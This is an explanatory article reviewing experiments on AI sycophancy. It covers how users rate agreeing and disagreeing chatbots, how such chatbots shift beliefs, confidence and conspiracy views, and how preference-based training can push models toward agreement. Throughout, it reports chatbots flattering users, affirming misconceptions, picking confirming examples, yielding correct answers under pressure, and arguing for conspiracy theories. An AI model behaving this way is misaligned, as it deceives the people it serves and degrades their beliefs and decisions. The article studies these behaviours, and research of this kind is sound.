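People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the AI's competence and integrity more, by 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments, and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. In the live chats, endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points and willingness to return by 0.61 points, on scales from 1 to 7.

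In the Reddit dilemmas, the disapproving reply agreed with the forum's verdict, so it is hard to argue that people marked it down for giving worse advice. It also left them with a more accurate view of how others saw the quarrel. In the first experiment, people who read the endorsing reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" than people who read the disapproving one. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody had voted on those quarrels. Some participants must have been largely in the right, and a model that disapproved of them anyway may have deserved its lower rating.

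The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply. Believing that a person had written it raised the quality rating by 0.64 points, and telling participants they were right raised it by 0.90, so endorsement had at least as large an effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. They considered including a neutral reply, but readers often took neutrality as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether people were rewarding the AI for agreeing or punishing it for disagreeing.

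### A choice of three styles

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral style of AI response. In one of its five studies, 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of three versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. The versions appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then chose the version they most wanted to keep talking to.

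Of the 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other two versions and 102 chose the other, but we can't tell from it which was which. The neutral and challenging versions were therefore almost equally popular. People seem to have disliked an AI withholding agreement nearly as much as they disliked it arguing with them, which suggests that they were mostly rewarding affirmation. Still, after trying all three versions, 45% preferred an AI that didn't simply take their side.

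People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than people who chose either of the others to say their choice had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

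Ibrahim and colleagues found the same split between feeling supported and getting good information in another study, in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. People rated the sycophantic version clearly higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but the ratings for practical advice and new perspectives hardly differed. A company might therefore see little of the penalty if it asked users whether they had learned something, but would see much more if it asked how the conversation felt.

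The preference also lasts longer than one conversation. In a study of 1,364 people over three weeks and 12 sessions, in which some people used no AI, participants who talked to the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than participants who talked to the neutral or challenging version did. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

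These people were seeking advice about their own lives and may have wanted sympathy more than someone checking a dosage would. The topics in the three-week study were also chosen so that the user was considering something unwise or had already done it.

### Is it the disagreement or the manner?

A chatbot that disagrees with users usually also differs in tone from one that agrees, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap they found. They told their accuracy-first version to "skip unnecessary praise and filler" and to stop once it had made its point, while they told the sycophantic versions to be warm. It matters how much of the gap is due to tone, because a company could make a brusque chatbot warmer without making it less accurate.

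Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions the same instructions on tone, which makes tone a less likely explanation for their result, though still a possible one. To make the neutral version, they had the model remove anything validating in a second pass, and this may also have made its replies sound colder.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of agreement in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 British participants chat for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 about one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. They assigned the AI a side at random and separately gave it an outgoing or reserved personality. Supporters and opponents both talked to AIs on each side, so the design resembles the older experiments in which people on both sides of a question rated the same arguments.

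People were about equally satisfied overall with the AIs that argued for a proposal and those that argued against it, with average ratings of 3.43 and 3.54 out of 5. But people who already agreed with an AI found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with the conversation. This is a disagreement penalty in the strict sense, or close to it, because neither side's case was clearly better received. The penalty was modest. The correlations between people's opinions and their ratings for competence, trust and satisfaction ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 in size, so opinions explained at most about 8% of the variation in those ratings. However, the conversations were live, so the AI may have become more combative with people who argued back.

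People rated the outgoing personality 0.39 points warmer than the reserved one, but not significantly more competent or trustworthy. Friendliness alone raised the AI's ratings much less than sharing the user's opinion did.

Eder and colleagues also asked people for their opinions before and after the chat. People rated an AI as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their answers moved more when it disagreed. Some of that larger movement may be regression to the mean, which would also move answers towards a disagreeing AI, and the study had no group without an AI to measure this effect. But regression to the mean can't explain why opinions moved an average of about 0.2 points towards the AI's side, because that side was chosen at random. The AIs did persuade people, but people's ratings of how persuasive they were were a poor guide to how much their opinions moved.

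The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a friendlier manner removes the penalty. They wrote both the endorsing and the disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. If people had objected mainly to a cold delivery, they should have responded better to the warm disapproval. Style made no significant difference to ratings of quality, trust in the AI's competence or willingness to return. It affected only trust in the AI's integrity, which endorsement raised by about half a point less in the warm style than in the machine-like one, a barely significant difference.

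So making a polite criticism warmer probably doesn't help much. The experiment can't show whether making a rude criticism polite would help, because even the machine-like replies were polite. It also didn't test more skilful ways of disagreeing, such as first acknowledging what is right in the user's view. Naveed and Fain's mildly sycophantic version did something like this, and people rated it about as highly as the default, but it gave up correct answers under pressure more often.

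In another experiment, people gave the AI better ratings when its manner was soft, even when it took a side. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told GPT-4o to take one side, the other, or neither. A different AI model read the transcripts and judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. People in the sycophantic conversations felt better afterwards, felt more in agreement with the AI and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more or less than other people's.

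Frantzi and colleagues think that the AI's manner made up for its disagreement, because a sycophantic manner was more strongly linked to users feeling in agreement with the AI when it had taken a side than when it had no assigned side. This comparison is fragile because the judge found sycophancy in 98.2% of the conversations with no assigned side, leaving only about three without it. The researchers also did not assign the manner at random, so the AI may have been more accommodating with people who were already enjoying themselves.

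*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that, in a set of experiments, people enjoyed flattering chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but became more certain because of the one-sided facts they heard. If that holds generally, a chatbot could combine balanced facts with some validation, and users would enjoy it almost as much. But people in the same experiments considered disagreeing chatbots highly biased and sycophantic ones unbiased, so validation may not win over a user who takes a correction as a sign of bias.

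Together, these experiments make it unlikely that manner explains the whole penalty, though it may well explain why the penalty was larger in some experiments than in others. Satisfaction fell by 16% of the length of the scale in Naveed and Fain's discussions, while quality ratings fell by about 8% in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the accuracy-first version also had the blunter instructions.

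### Where approval levels off

People in Naveed and Fain's discussions approved less of an AI that agreed with them less than the default did, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default for respect, satisfaction or trust. This suggests that people don't simply like agreement, because then the most sycophantic version should have had the highest ratings.

One reason may be that the default was already very agreeable. In tests where a user stated a view and then asked a question about it, the default gave the answer that matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for an unbiased model. When a user said they liked a piece of writing or mathematical work, the default's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that had a clear result, slightly more often than that of the two versions told to be sycophantic.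 Users may not have been able to tell the three versions apart in a brief chat about plastics.

The rating scale is another reason for the levelling-off. The default already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so many people must have given it full marks and couldn't give a higher rating to a version they liked more. Some of the levelling-off could disappear if people chose between two answers instead of rating one.

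However, some people do find agreement excessive. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately in a study of 224 Americans, who discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. Half talked to an AI that adapted to their opinion, and half to one that kept giving both pros and cons. Within each half, some got praise and others a neutral, professional tone. The AI that adapted irritated people less. But when it also praised them, they found it less authentic than the balanced AI that praised them (3.55 compared with 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Without praise, the AI that adapted seemed more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 compared with 3.71).

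Twenty-six people whose AI both agreed with them and praised them were sceptical of this in their comments, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. By contrast, a man whose AI agreed with him in a neutral tone doubted that it did so because of its programming, writing, "I think I was making good points". Agreement without flattery may be harder for users to notice, and therefore to mark down.

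Sun and Wang conclude that agreement combined with praise lowers trust, but they base this on a statistical link between authenticity and trust. People rated the praising AI only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 compared with 4.81), so the study may understate the effect of obvious flattery. Because the AI that didn't adapt was balanced, the study shows how people respond to an AI that declines to take their side, which is milder than contradicting them.

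People may also like an agreeable AI less when its mistakes are obvious. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) studied 100 people using an older generation of models. One group used an AI that gave false answers to match what the user seemed to believe. That group relied on the AI only 58% of the time and trusted it less after the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants likewise gave lower ratings to a chatbot that had been made more sycophantic.

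Ratings therefore seem to rise steeply as an AI goes from often disagreeing with users to usually agreeing, then level off, and perhaps fall once the flattery becomes obvious or the answers are plainly wrong. No single experiment has traced the whole curve, and the points where ratings level off or fall probably depend on the task. A user will find out within a minute if the AI wrongly approved a spreadsheet formula, but may never find out that it wrongly took their side in a quarrel with a sister.

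## What agreeing and disagreeing AI does to beliefs and choices

A chatbot could leave someone surer of a mistaken belief by agreeing with them, or by contradicting them and provoking a backfire. Naveed and Fain's experiment was too small to compare these risks. Other experiments have been larger, and those that included people who got no advice can show whether a conversation changed people's beliefs or choices, and in which direction.

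### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decision tasks each, chosen at random from 30 that other economists had put together. Participants decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Seven of the tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had correct answers.

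Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot favored the user's leaning, which 62% of the considerations it raised supported, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

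If such advice pushes people further the way they already lean, it should widen the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the change like this, where "up" means towards the higher number on the answer scale:

change in gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect of the chat on people leaning down

Without a chat, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103. This narrowed the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, even though the chatbot mostly told people what they wanted to hear. The gap shrank at least marginally significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew in only one, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

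With the more sycophantic version, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. The extra sycophancy cancelled the effect of the advice but didn't push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Most of those who predicted a narrower gap thought that flattery would backfire, perhaps by being so obvious that people would reconsider. If so, the more sycophantic version should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed it less. Only 2.4% of the experts, or about six people, expected the chatbot to narrow the gap and sycophancy to reduce that effect. Asking about sycophancy first may have nudged the experts toward the wrong answer.

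A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. On the tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. On most of the other tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, nobody can say whether people made better choices. On both kinds of task, people became more confident that they had made the best decision.

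People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on scales from 1 to 5, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, which raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points. The ratings are also weak evidence about how people react to disagreement, since both versions took the user's side.

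The result doesn't seem to depend on an unusually frank chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other AI models. Every model gave more support than opposition, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

### Making allowances for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it, which would explain how a slanted adviser can bring people's views closer together. In their model, the AI has its own estimate of the best answer and shifts it towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect and combines the result with their own view.

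Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One favors $60 and the other $40, so they start $20 apart. The AI's own estimate is $50, and both people give its advice as much weight as their own opinion.

| Shift by the AI | Shift users expect | What the AI recommends | After users' allowance | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $60 and $40 | $50 and $50 | $55 and $45 | $10 |
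| $20 | $10 | $70 and $30 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $30 | $10 | $80 and $20 | $70 and $30 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $10 | None | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |

When users expect exactly as much flattery as they get, they work out the AI's honest estimate and their views move closer together. If the AI flatters them more than they expect, their views move less close together, and with enough unexpected flattery they move apart. The experiment matches the top two rows if the ordinary chatbot was about as flattering as the products people already use and the other version was more flattering. The last row shows a naive user, who takes an ordinary amount of flattery at face value and learns nothing from the advice.

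The main evidence for this account is that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less. The weekly users may have learned how much to discount the AI's advice. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight, which would also bring them closer together.

The chatbot's facts may also have mattered more than any allowance people made for its flattery. People moved closer together in conversations where it stated more facts and, on the tasks with correct answers, where it mentioned a number near the right one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive remarks made criticism easier to accept. These correlations within conversations could have other causes, but they don't suggest that an AI has to flatter people before it can inform them.

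### Political conversations

People may be more attached to their views on abortion than to their guess about a stock fund. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested political attitudes in the three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers told the chatbot to validate people's views in one group and to question them in another, and gave it no instructions in the third. A control group discussed owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

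The researchers measured people's certainty and how extreme their attitudes were, meaning how far the attitudes lay from the middle of the scale. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. The chatbot without instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

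The disagreeing chatbot didn't harden people's views on average, since both extremity and certainty fell. The scale left room for views to become more extreme, as they did with the sycophantic chatbot. Some individuals' views may still have hardened. The effects were also small, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that chatbots told to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only in some of the comparisons.

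Given the choice, participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeing ones, which they considered biased. The argument about approval training predicts this combination, and the experiment found it with a proper control group. The experiment can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, because a moderate view on gun control is no more correct than an extreme one.

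The third experiment separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some of the 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that gave facts for or against their view, and others talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed without giving facts. When the chatbots used facts, agreement left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreement did. Without facts, attitudes were about equally extreme whichever side the chatbot took. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

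The finding that participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased is hard to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's account, because people have no reason to discount advice from an adviser they think is unbiased. Perhaps people discount praise but not a one-sided choice of facts, which is harder to notice.

In another experiment, a politically biased chatbot persuaded people from both parties. Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and colleagues asked participants to act as a city's mayor and divide a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants discussed their plan with a chatbot, then made a final version. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* quotes Fisher as saying that people came to mirror the model's bias after a few exchanges, regardless of their initial partisanship. If disagreement usually backfired,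 people whose party opposed the model's bias should have moved away from its views.

Some users may not notice when a chatbot politely disagrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them and presented themselves as members of the user's own group or the other one. Most people could tell which side the chatbot had taken, but they recognised disagreement less often than agreement, especially when it came from their own group. The researchers suspect that the respectful tone hid the disagreement. The results held among people who had clearly recognised the chatbot's position, so the effects on opinion didn't depend on the disagreement going unnoticed.

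People may respect an opposing chatbot's reasoning without trusting the chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people used an opposing, a supportive or a balanced chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The opposing chatbot scored lowest for trust, at 4.56, against 5.17 for the supportive one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Yet its users tended to praise its arguments as logical.

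### More confident but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that agreement can mislead even a perfectly reasonable person who has no wish to be flattered. They treat sycophancy as a way of choosing examples. While an honest chatbot shows the user examples of how the world is, a sycophantic one shows examples of how it would be if the user were right, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

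A bag of marbles shows how this works. A hundred people know that the bag is either type A, with 80% red marbles and 20% blue, or type B, with 40% red and 60% blue. They all think there is a 60% chance that it is type A. Batista and Griffiths assume that people voice a hypothesis as often as they think it likely, so 60 of them tell the chatbot it is type A and 40 say type B. The chatbot then shows each person one marble, and they update their belief by Bayes' rule:

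after a red marble, belief in type A = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75%

after a blue marble, belief in type A = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 33%

A sycophantic chatbot draws the marble from whichever type of bag the person named. The 60 people who said type A see red 80% of the time, so their average belief in type A rises from 60% to 67%. The 40 who said type B see red only 40% of the time, so their average belief in type B rises from 40% to 50%. Both groups become more confident in what they said, but the average belief in type A across all 100 people is still exactly 60%. These results don't depend on what the bag actually contains.

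With an honest chatbot, the marbles people see depend on what is in the bag. If the bag is type B, everyone sees red 40% of the time, and the group's average belief in type A falls from 60% to 50%. With more marbles, the honest chatbot would bring everyone closer to the truth, while the sycophantic one would only make people surer of whatever they had guessed.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. All the sequences were meant to fit the true rule, but the instructions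 for choosing them differed.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of the people who used the chatbot without special instructions failed to find the rule, but on average they ended slightly more confident than they began. The fifth group used a chatbot that enthusiastically praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem here or in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

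Sequences that contradicted people's guesses made them less sure on average, so contradiction didn't backfire in this experiment either. But people had no reason to feel loyal to a guess about three numbers. Contradicting sequences also helped people less than random ones did, and they led people to discover the rule at a rate close enough to that for fitting sequences that the difference could be chance. A chatbot that always objects is also selecting its examples, and people may learn less from examples selected for any purpose than from a random sample.

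More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, though too few to explain differences this large. A more serious limitation is that nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot. Wason's original participants mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guesses, so people working alone might have done as badly as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The experiment shows that the ordinary chatbot was much less helpful than random examples, but not that using it was worse than working alone.

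### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people believed their favoured conspiracy theory less after talking with an AI that answered their particular reasons for it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, describe that effect as durable and substantial. Conspiracy theories should be a hard test for correction, because believers can treat evidence against the theory as part of the plot.

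Boissin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 955 people who were at least 50% confident in a conspiracy theory or in some other claim that experts reject. Each person had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which presented facts meant to lower their confidence. Belief fell by ten points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by five for the other claims. It made no clear difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, or whether the AI wrote in a more human style. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also report a reduction, and conclude that it happened despite people knowing they were talking to an AI, not because of it.

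Boissin and colleagues chose people with high initial confidence, so regression to the mean could explain some of the fall. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because in earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked to the AI about an unrelated subject hardly changed their belief.

AI's persuasive power can also increase people's belief in false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, from an average of about 55. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false,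 so the AI usually made people's beliefs more accurate when it argued against a theory and less accurate when it argued for one.

Participants rated the harmful AI, which argued for the theory, more favorably than the one that argued against it. They found its arguments stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and less adversarial, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whose AI argued against the theory. Participants rated the two AIs about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI arguing against a theory had to challenge a belief people found partly credible, while the other AI affirmed it.

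These results come close to what Step 4 of the argument requires, because the same experiment measured both ratings and beliefs, mostly on questions with a known answer, and the AI that improved beliefs got lower ratings. The gap reflects more than disagreement, though, because the two AIs also made different arguments, and a claim about a secret plot may be more surprising than a reason to doubt it. The penalty was also mild, since people still rated the AI that argued against the theory well above the middle of the scale and trusted AI more afterward.

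The experiment also tested correction just after the AI had strengthened people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The researchers told these participants that the AI had misled them, and the participants then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction. On average there was no sign of backfire, though people may have been unusually ready to drop a belief once researchers had admitted to planting it.

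GPT-4o's standard safeguards did little to stop it from increasing belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12, while its case against one remained about as effective. In the final experiment, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories.

### Which risk has better evidence

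There is better evidence that agreement entrenches people's views than that disagreement does. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain than a chat about pets did. People also became surer of wrong answers when they saw examples chosen to fit their guesses. None of these experiments found that an AI's disagreement hardened views on average, whether the subject was gun control, a number puzzle or a conspiracy theory.

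However, most of the evidence against agreement comes from chatbots that researchers had told to be sycophantic. The results for ordinary chatbots conflict. The table shows the main effects of chatbots that researchers told to support the user, told to challenge the user, or gave neither instruction.

| Experiment | Ordinary chatbot | Supportive chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, compared with no chat | Opposite-leaning people 0.22 standard deviations closer | No clear change | Not tested |
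| Rathje and colleagues, compared with a chat about pets | Attitudes not clearly more extreme | Attitudes more extreme by 2.7 points | Attitudes less extreme by 2.3 points |
| Batista and Griffiths, compared with people's own first answers | Confidence up 5.4 points | Confidence up 9.5 points | Confidence down 20.6 points |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, while Batista and Griffiths measured confidence. A person can move away from their first leaning while growing more confident in where they end up, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did on average.

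The chatbots also differed in what they could teach. One that knows how tax brackets work can improve a user's estimate even while praising it. In the number puzzle, the chatbot mainly contributed by choosing the next sequence, so when it chose one that fitted the user's guess, it could teach the user little else. In ordinary chatbots, sycophancy probably does less damage when the AI brings knowledge from outside the conversation than when it mostly elaborates on what the user has told it, as it might with a business idea or a quarrel.

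In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, people felt more in the right after an AI endorsed them than after it disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show what people would have thought without an AI. The endorsement may have made them more certain, the disapproval may have made them reconsider, or both.

The two mathematical models differ mainly in what users know about the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's users expect a slant and correct for it, while Batista and Griffiths' users take each example as a fair sample. Both assumptions are probably true of some people some of the time. Someone who has heard a chatbot call every idea brilliant may ignore its next compliment but still not suspect that the chatbot left out counterexamples.

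Nearly all of these conversations lasted only minutes, so they can't show what months of agreement would do. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. The AI affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the AI affirms that too. No experiment here ran a conversation long enough to test for such a spiral, or repeated an AI's objections often enough to test whether people who tolerate one correction would eventually resist repeated ones.

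## How a lower rating becomes a training signal

People often give an AI a lower rating for disagreeing with them, even when the disagreement leaves them better informed. The effect of those ratings on the AI's later answers depends on how developers use them in training.

### From people's choices to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers start with a model that has already learned from examples of good answers, have it write two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with an explanation, and the other advises the student to just say they were busy. A person who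 picks the polite answer adds one comparison to the data.

The developers then adjust the reward model until its scores, called rewards, predict people's choices as well as possible, usually with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, because the difference stays the same. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows from assuming that people perceive each answer's reward with some random error and pick the answer whose reward seems higher.

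Finally, the developers adjust the AI model itself to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared, and without the penalty the AI might also give the same high-scoring answer every time. The developers try to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this rule has a simple form:

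trained probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, the penalty is weak and small differences in reward have large effects. Rafailov and colleagues' method skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. But it has the same optimum, so it would also pass on any bias in people's choices.

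### How an accurate correction loses

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold. The model can correct them or agree. Compared with the agreeing answer, the correction gains 0.5 in reward because it is better, and loses 0.8 because it disagrees. Its reward is therefore 0.3 lower, and the chance that a rater prefers it is

1 ÷ (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 43%

If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the correction with probability

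0.5 × e^(−0.3 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × e^(−0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.5) ≈ 5%

The raters were almost evenly split, but the trained model corrects the user only about one time in twenty.

This calculation doesn't include the user's belief. With the same ratings, the answer would still be 5% whether the correction persuaded every user, persuaded none or backfired. A change of belief can affect training only if it affects the rating, for example because some people rate a correction higher when they learn something from it. The 0.5 would already include that effect.

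The result depends on β and on how the model behaved before training. The table shows how often the trained model gives the correction when its reward is 0.3 lower.

| Starting chance of the correction | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 27% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 77% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 83% |

A model that almost always corrects mistakes before training mostly keeps doing so afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that training has little to amplify when the starting model is confident of the answer whatever the user thinks. The disagreement penalty does the most damage when the starting model is unsure. Real training only approximates the formula, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast any product's behaviour.

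### When users reveal a view, and when raters differ

If the same user had asked neutrally whether antibiotics cure colds, and no rater had a view of their own, only the quality difference of 0.5 would affect the ratings. Raters would then prefer the accurate answer 62% of the time, and the trained model would give it more than 99% of the time. So one model could answer a neutral question correctly almost always and still agree with nearly every user who states the misconception. The reward model can learn this pattern because it scores each answer together with the prompt. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue doesn't remove the bias, because raters prefer whichever side the user has taken.

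Raters may also have views that the user never mentioned. Suppose the question is neutral but raters take 0.8 off any answer that contradicts their own belief. If half of them believe antibiotics work for colds, 43% of the believers and 79% of the others prefer the accurate answer, or 61% overall. The trained model then gives that answer about 99% of the time. If nine in ten raters are believers, only 46% of all raters prefer the accurate answer, and the trained model gives it about 18% of the time. A misconception that most raters share can therefore get into the model without any user stating it.

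A reward model trained on pooled choices also doesn't capture how much each answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a model ranks answers by how often they win comparisons on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

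Suppose, for example, that 80% of students gain one point of benefit from the other material and 20% gain ten points from reading about the grant. The grant information does more good on average, at 2 points per student compared with 0.8. But if every student chooses the answer that benefits them, the grant information wins only 20% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, a model that initially offered it in half of its answers would end up offering it in about one in a million. A warning about a rare drug interaction could lose in the same way, because it mildly annoys many users and protects a few.

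The experiments with live chatbots suggested that approval tends to level off once an AI is agreeable. This limits flattery but does little to make corrections more common. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to correct the user, agree plainly or agree effusively. If both kinds of agreement earn the same reward and the correction earns 0.3 less, the trained model gives the correction 2% of the time and splits the rest evenly. If raters find the effusive answer excessive and it earns 0.2 less than the plain one, the trained model agrees plainly 84% of the time and effusively 11%, and still gives the correction only 4% of the time.

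### Whether real choices favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected the crowd-workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the more truthful answer, other things being equal.

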